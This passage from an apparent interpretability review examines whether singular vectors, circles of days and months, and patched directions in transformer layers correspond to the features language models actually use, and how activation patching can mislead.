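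The integral also leaves out a weaker signal that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency. The researchers found that this signal supports the correct answer in exactly the cases where the main signal fades. Without it, the integral predicts that the scores shrink towards zero for some values of $a-b$, but the model's scores mostly don't. A formula with this shrinkage explains 86 per cent of the variance in the model's scores, and one without it explains 98 per cent.

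The pattern held less uniformly across 150 more models trained from other random seeds. In 100 of the 151 models, including the original, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Of those 100, 78 showed a close doubling of phases on every circle, and 54 had roughly even spacing. Across the 100, errors were below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the circles. The account therefore fits many of these networks well, but not all. It could also apply to the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which respond at regular intervals too, and comparing their input and output phases would test that.

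## Are the linear components the features the model uses?

Yip and colleagues could work out what each neuron in their network did because the network had one task and they already knew the answer. Nobody has an equivalent answer for a language model. Its features could be singular vectors, trained rank-one pieces, transcoder units or neurons, and a good fit to a layer's outputs doesn't show which of these the model uses. There is an argument for expecting features to be directions, and another for expecting singular value decomposition to find them, but neither carries over easily to feedforward layers.

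### A fixed reader needs a fixed direction

Neurons, attention heads and the unembedding read the residual stream with the same weights for every text. If the model represents France along the same direction whether a text uses its name or the phrase "the country of the Eiffel Tower", the same weights can detect it in both cases.

The preprint *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) turns this into a theorem. If a property occurs in many contexts and a later part of the model can recover it with a linear reading, then there is a fixed vector $w$ for which $w\cdot h(c)$ depends only on the property's value, where $h(c)$ is the residual stream in context $c$. The residual streams of two contexts with the same value can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$, so the information that this reader uses lies along $w$ in every context.

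The conclusion follows quickly because the theorem already assumes a fixed $w$. The theorem also describes what the reader responds to, not what earlier layers write. With $w=(1,0)$, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ give the same reading, so earlier layers could represent France by either. If a property needs several readings, the theorem gives a shared subspace with several dimensions. Saurez and colleagues get a single direction only by adding it as a further condition.

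The theorem has been applied to the unembedding and to the part of attention that moves information between tokens, but it is harder to apply to feedforward layers. Suppose the useful property is that a coordinate $x_1$ is far from zero, whether positive or negative. Two neurons, each reading one direction, can detect this by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1)$. But the property doesn't correspond to any single direction, because no linear function puts both $-2$ and $2$ on one side of a threshold and $0$ on the other.

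In the same preprint, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the unembedding. In some runs this network reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear readout of the same vectors reached only about 20 per cent. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear readout worked too. The researchers take this as support for their theorem, since a nonlinear readout allowed representations that a linear one couldn't use. But a feedforward layer is also a nonlinear readout, so the same result weakens the argument as applied to features that only feedforward layers use. The argument still covers features that attention heads or the unembedding use, and feedforward layers can read those too.

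There is also some direct evidence for shared directions. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers compared the vector for a class name, such as a country or animal, with average vectors for phrases that implied a class without naming it. In 86 to 98 per cent of attention heads, depending on the subject, the name was closer to phrases about its own class than to phrases about others. A head counts however small the difference is.

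### When singular vectors match features

If features are directions, a matrix that has to respond to a feature may develop a singular vector along that feature's direction. Franco and colleagues tested this in a toy model where they could see both the features and the singular vectors. The model has 20 features in 10 dimensions, and each token is a sum of features. One part of the model has to recover the strength of each feature. The other part is an attention head, which scores a pair of tokens $r$ and $s$ by $r^{\top}\Omega s$, where $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key matrices. They trained the head to attend when $r$ contained one particular feature and $s$ contained another.

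After training, $\Omega$ had one large singular value, with singular vectors along those two features. The two features had also become perpendicular to all the others. The same happened with 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions. In a version with four pairs, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors was above 0.99 over five random seeds.

Rare features were an exception. When each feature appeared in 3.8 per cent of tokens, only two of the four pairs matched the expected singular vectors, and at 2 per cent only one did. Franco and colleagues explain that the relevant pairs then occur too rarely for the model to learn them. A real model trains for much longer, but many features of language are also much rarer than those tested here.

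For a single pair, with the features held fixed, they derive the best matrix:

$$\Omega^*=\alpha\,\big(\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1\big)\big(\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1\big)^{\top},\qquad \Sigma_X=\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top},\quad \Sigma_Y=\sum_i y_iy_i^{\top}.$$

Here $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the two features the head looks for, the sums run over all features, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. This matrix has rank one. Its singular vectors match $x_1$ and $y_1$ exactly if the features spread evenly in all directions, because $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are then multiples of the identity. If they are only roughly even, so that $\Sigma_X$ is proportional to $I+E_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ to $I+E_Y$, the angle $\theta$ between a feature and its singular vector satisfies

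$$\sin\theta<\frac{\tau}{1-\tau},\qquad \tau=2\|E_X\|+2\|E_Y\|+4\|E_X\|\,\|E_Y\|,$$

as long as $\tau<1$ and both errors are below one half. If both errors have size 0.05, the angle is at most about 15 degrees. At 0.1 the bound is already 52 degrees, which guarantees very little. The variances of activations in GPT-2 small are far more uneven than this, although they also reflect how often and how strongly each feature occurs. The derivation also assumes that the target attention comes from a matrix of this same form, so the head only has to copy it.

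In a real model the features are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the idea. The attention score splits into one term for each pair of singular vectors,

$$r^{\top}\Omega s=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(r\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot s).$$

If singular vectors match features, and a token pair contains few of the features a head responds to, a few terms should make up most of the pair's attention score. This was tested for 12 heads of Pythia-160m on one prompt, using each token's score relative to the other tokens. The score became concentrated in fewer terms during training, and typically one to four were enough to reach the total. Many of the largest terms came from small singular values. Most of the heads examined in GPT-2 small also needed only a few terms.

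The small counts are weaker evidence than they seem because terms can have opposite signs. If the terms are 10, −9 and 5, the first alone exceeds the total of 6. A control that randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values gives better evidence. With the rotated vectors, the terms no longer became more concentrated during training, by a measure that ignores signs. The trained singular vectors are therefore special for these tokens, but they are not necessarily individual features. Franco and colleagues note that some may instead follow directions that many features share.

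### What changes in a feedforward layer

One SVD of $\Omega$ describes the whole attention score, but a feedforward layer has an activation function between its two matrices, so the singular vectors on the residual stream side leave out part of what it computes. $W_{\text{in}}$ must still read features along some directions. However, the training loss depends on how the neurons transform those readings, and no theorem shows that training on this loss aligns the singular vectors of $W_{\text{in}}$ with the features.

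The closest feedforward equivalent of the attention score is a bilinear layer's output along one direction, $x^{\top}Qx$, where the same token appears on both sides. An attention head that responds to $x_1$ in one token and $y_1$ in another can have those two directions as its left and right singular vectors. But when a bilinear layer multiplies two perpendicular features of the same token, with equal length, its eigenvectors lie along their sum and difference, as with the product $x_1x_2$, so even here the individual eigenvectors don't match the features.

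Features may also have less tendency to become perpendicular in a feedforward layer than in an attention head. When Franco and colleagues trained their toy model without the attention head, the 20 features formed 10 pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. This arrangement works for neurons because their activation function can remove the negative interference, while the attention score has no threshold for each feature.

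### Two features 60 degrees apart

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two features, represented by unit vectors 60 degrees apart, and suppose that one neuron reads each. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that stand for the two neurons, the input matrix is

$$W=u_1f_1^{\top}+u_2f_2^{\top}.$$

Each of these rank-one pieces reads one feature. The SVD gives different pieces. Since $f_1\cdot f_2=\tfrac12$,

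$$W^{\top}W(f_1+f_2)=\tfrac32\,(f_1+f_2),\qquad W^{\top}W(f_1-f_2)=\tfrac12\,(f_1-f_2).$$

The singular vectors therefore lie along the sum and the difference of the two features, with singular values $\sqrt{3/2}\approx1.22$ and $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$. The SVD recovers neither feature, because the first singular vector is 30 degrees from both features and the second is 60 degrees from the line through each.

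In this matrix, $f_1$ also drives the second neuron at half strength. Other weights can make each feature drive only its own neuron, so that the two features produce exactly perpendicular outputs. The singular vectors stay the same, with singular values of 1.41 for the difference of the features and 0.82 for their sum.

Even when the features are almost perpendicular, at 85 degrees, the singular vectors still lie along their sum and difference if the neurons read both features equally strongly. Unequal strengths bring the leading singular vector closer to the stronger feature. In the 60-degree example, doubling the first neuron's weights puts the leading singular vector only 7 degrees from $f_1$, but the other is still 37 degrees from $f_2$. The toy model with several pairs had this advantage because Franco and colleagues gave each pair a different target score.

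There is also a limit on numbers. $W_{\text{in}}$ in GPT-2 small has only 768 singular directions in the residual stream, or 1,536 if the two ends of each direction stand for different features. Superposition leaves room for far more. In $d$ dimensions, two random directions have a cosine similarity larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value with a probability of at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. With $n$ directions there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so some set of $n$ directions keeps every pair below $\varepsilon$ whenever

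$$n<e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}.$$

For $d=768$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, this allows about 30 million directions, with no two closer than 72 degrees. The calculation estimates how many features could fit, not how many GPT-2 has or how many a single layer responds to.

One reply, based on the toy model, is that the features a matrix needs may become perpendicular during training. But this uses up many dimensions. In the run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the 40 features that the head needed became nearly perpendicular to all the others. If they are also perpendicular to one another, the remaining 60 have to share 10 dimensions. Different layers probably need different features too, and the stream doesn't have enough dimensions for all of them to be perpendicular.

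When Franco and colleagues gave a head more feature pairs than it had dimensions, most singular vectors still matched one feature each. The pairs with the lowest target scores all shared the last singular vector, and the head could no longer distinguish them. If feedforward matrices behave similarly, some singular vectors may match single features while others mix several. A mixture could still be informative if the model represents related features with similar vectors, because the singular vector would then be roughly their average.

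### Features that need more than one direction

The linear representation hypothesis is often taken to include two separate claims, that each feature needs only one dimension and that features occupy fixed linear subspaces, so a matrix can extract them. Two 2024 papers give counterexamples, one to each claim.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, could be two independent features. Points on a circle can't be split this way, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

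Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and plotted what each group reconstructed. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. They then intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models use them to add days and months.

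This result contradicts only the first claim, because a circle lies in a plane and a matrix can project onto any direction in that plane. Engels and colleagues say in a footnote that their features are linear in this sense. If a matrix passes the whole circle on unchanged, its two singular values for that plane are equal, so the SVD identifies the plane but not two particular vectors in it.

Later work has questioned whether models use the whole circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a smooth closed curve through the average vectors for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B, then moved the vector for a day along this curve. In layer 2, the model's predictions changed little near each day's average and quickly in between. In layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. They found the same sevenfold pattern in Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, and concluded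 that the model has seven separate states rather than one continuous circle.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that might fill the gaps between the days, such as the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that earlier and later times shifted a day's vector towards the neighbouring days. In Llama, Gupta and colleagues found that naming an hour moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the vector up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

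When a text was ambiguous between two days, the vector moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it. This fits a simpler description, in which each day has its own direction and the vector's length represents the model's confidence. The seven directions would overlap heavily, since neighbouring ones are only about 51 degrees apart, but each would be an ordinary one-dimensional feature. But days are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues say their result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour. They also note that low sensitivity to changes may not be a reliable sign of a normal state.

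Other replies, as Gupta and colleagues summarise them, reach different conclusions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found numbers arranged along a helix, which adds to the evidence for features with several dimensions. Prieto and colleagues (2026) found that correlations in the training data can produce circles. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using that circle to calculate, which is hard to reconcile with the interventions that Engels and colleagues report.

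Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) give the counterexample to the second claim in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time and keep all their memory in a single state vector, to repeat up to nine random tokens. The smallest networks learned to store the token at each position at a different scale.

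The number 0.314 stores three digits in a similar way. Adding 0.01 edits the middle digit, changing it from 1 to 2. But no fixed multiple of the number gives the middle digit, because the first digit contributes much more. One has to remove the first digit before reading the middle one. The table shows how often edits based on three descriptions of the state produced the right sequence.

| Description behind the edit | 64 dimensions | 256 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions |
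|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each token position | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| A scale for each token position | 87% | 91% | 94% |

Larger networks have separate subspaces, so networks seem to use the scale-based code only when they are short of space. The code is less useful in a transformer, because attention can retrieve information from earlier tokens. Csordás and colleagues show that training can produce a code without separate subspaces, but not that language models use one. If they did, a single matrix couldn't decode it, though a feedforward layer's nonlinear function might help.

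### When the right effect has the wrong cause

Changing a direction and watching the output seems a better way to test whether the model uses it. A common method is activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal state on one prompt with the corresponding part from another. To patch a single direction $v$ of unit length in a vector $h$, one takes the component along $v$ from the other prompt's vector $h'$:

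$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how this can go wrong, using a network that copies its input. The network turns $x$ into $h=(x,0,x)$ and outputs $2h_2+h_3$. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

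Suppose we patch from $x'=5$ into $x=1$ along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, a direction that doesn't involve the third unit. The hidden vector changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The patch uses a difference in the first unit to switch on the second, which makes it look as if the direction carried the signal.

This can easily happen in feedforward layers. In GPT-2 small, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden vector have no effect on the layer's output. The 2023 paper trained a direction among the neurons of layer 8 to encode the order of the names in sentences such as the one about Mary and John. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 per cent would mean that the model had no preference on average.

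| Part replaced | Reduction in preference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction among the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing every neuron's activation doesn't reduce the preference, but replacing the activations along a single direction removes almost half of it. Most of that effect disappears when the direction excludes the part that doesn't affect the layer's output, which suggests that the patch works mainly by activating a normally dormant pathway. Rank-one edits to the weights can do the same, which would explain an earlier finding that editing a layer can change a fact the model doesn't store there.

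Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects good directions. In the copying network, the third unit's direction is $(0,0,1)$, and the part of it that affects the output is $(0,0.4,0.2)$. When they patch with this shorter vector, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the direction that carries the signal.

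But the failure comes from the vector's length. The original test patches along the line this part spans, which requires scaling the part to unit length. With that scaling, the output is exactly 5. According to a footnote in the reply, scaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example it removes the discrepancy. The misleading direction also passes the scaled test, because when a network has one output, only one direction affects that output. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

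The test can be more informative in GPT-2. If two prompts' hidden vectors differ only along $v$, patching the scaled part has the same effect as patching $v$. The drop from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent shows that the vectors don't differ only along $v$. It doesn't prove that the direction is meaningless, since real prompts differ in many directions. Wu and colleagues are also right that activations naturally vary in directions the output ignores, so a useful description may include some of that variation.

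They also object that the trained direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. But the patch reduced the score difference by 46.7 per cent. On average, the model assigns the correct name about 33 times the probability of the other, and the patch lowers this ratio to between six and seven. The two papers disagree more about what to call the result than about layer 8. Neither provides evidence that the layer normally carries the order of the names.

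### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have used several kinds of evidence to argue that a component is a feature.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Readable top tokens | The direction is related to a subject | A mixture of related features also gives a readable list |
| Ablation (removing the direction) | The model needs something along it | Removal also damages overlapping features, and other layers may compensate |
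| Steering (adding to the direction) | Later layers respond to it | The response may use a pathway that ordinary text doesn't activate |
| Stability across seeds | Training produces it reliably | The pattern may come from the data or the method |
| Random-weight control | The result depends on training | It doesn't show which pieces the model uses |

The 60-degree example shows why a large ablation effect isn't enough to identify a feature. Suppose an input contains only $f_1$, with a reading of 1. Removing the direction along $f_1+f_2$, which is not a feature, lowers this reading to 0.25. It has the same effect on the reading of $f_2$ when the input contains only $f_2$. Removing the direction of $f_1$ itself eliminates $f_1$ but lowers the reading of $f_2$ only to 0.75. Removing the real feature therefore affects one property much more than the other, so an ablation test has to measure both.

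The effect of steering depends on the layer. With the days of the week, the same kind of movement produced stepwise changes in an early layer and a smoother change in a late one. The late result is better evidence of how the output responds to a vector than of the states the model normally uses. It also helps to check whether ordinary text ever produces the steered vector. Gupta and colleagues did this with about 50,000 web excerpts and found that the vectors formed seven clusters after they subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven days.

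Components are difficult to compare across language models trained from different seeds, because the models' residual streams don't share coordinates. Pearce and colleagues could compare eigenvectors for handwritten digits because every network takes the same pixels as input. Franco and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing singular vectors with the known features of the same network. For language models, one could compare which texts activate each component, but similar texts can activate different directions.

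Random-weight controls can expose methods that would give similar results for any network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues found that popular methods for highlighting the important pixels of an image produced similar highlights whether or not the network had been trained. Pythia's early checkpoints serve as a similar control for its attention heads, since the concentration of terms appeared only with training. If a result passes this kind of control, the architecture alone can't explain it, but any learned structure could be responsible.

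Dictionaries built from activations alone, such as sparse autoencoders, do not take the model's weights into account. Franco and colleagues cite Chughtai and Bushnaq for the suggestion that this causes problems. The directions a sparse autoencoder learns depend on which features occur together in the text. Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately and has different weights for each, but the autoencoder's training text mentions only red squares and blue circles. The dictionary can then use one unit for "red square" and one for "blue circle", even though the model would handle a blue square without difficulty.

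The circle of days raises the same issue. Engels and colleagues explain that the sparsity penalty encourages an autoencoder to cover a circle with many separate directions. This would happen whether later layers treat the days as separate or use the circle as a whole, so the number of directions in the dictionary can't show which they do.

This doubt remains even when two methods based on activations agree. Saurez and colleagues found that autoencoder features line up with the vectors for class names and regard this as convergent evidence, but both methods use the same model's activations. The SVD of a weight matrix has the opposite weakness, because it ignores which inputs occur. Transcoders and parameter decomposition use both text and the model's computation, so the criticism is less serious for them. It still applies to some extent, since the memorising unit in Olah's transcoder came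 from a repeated input in the training data.
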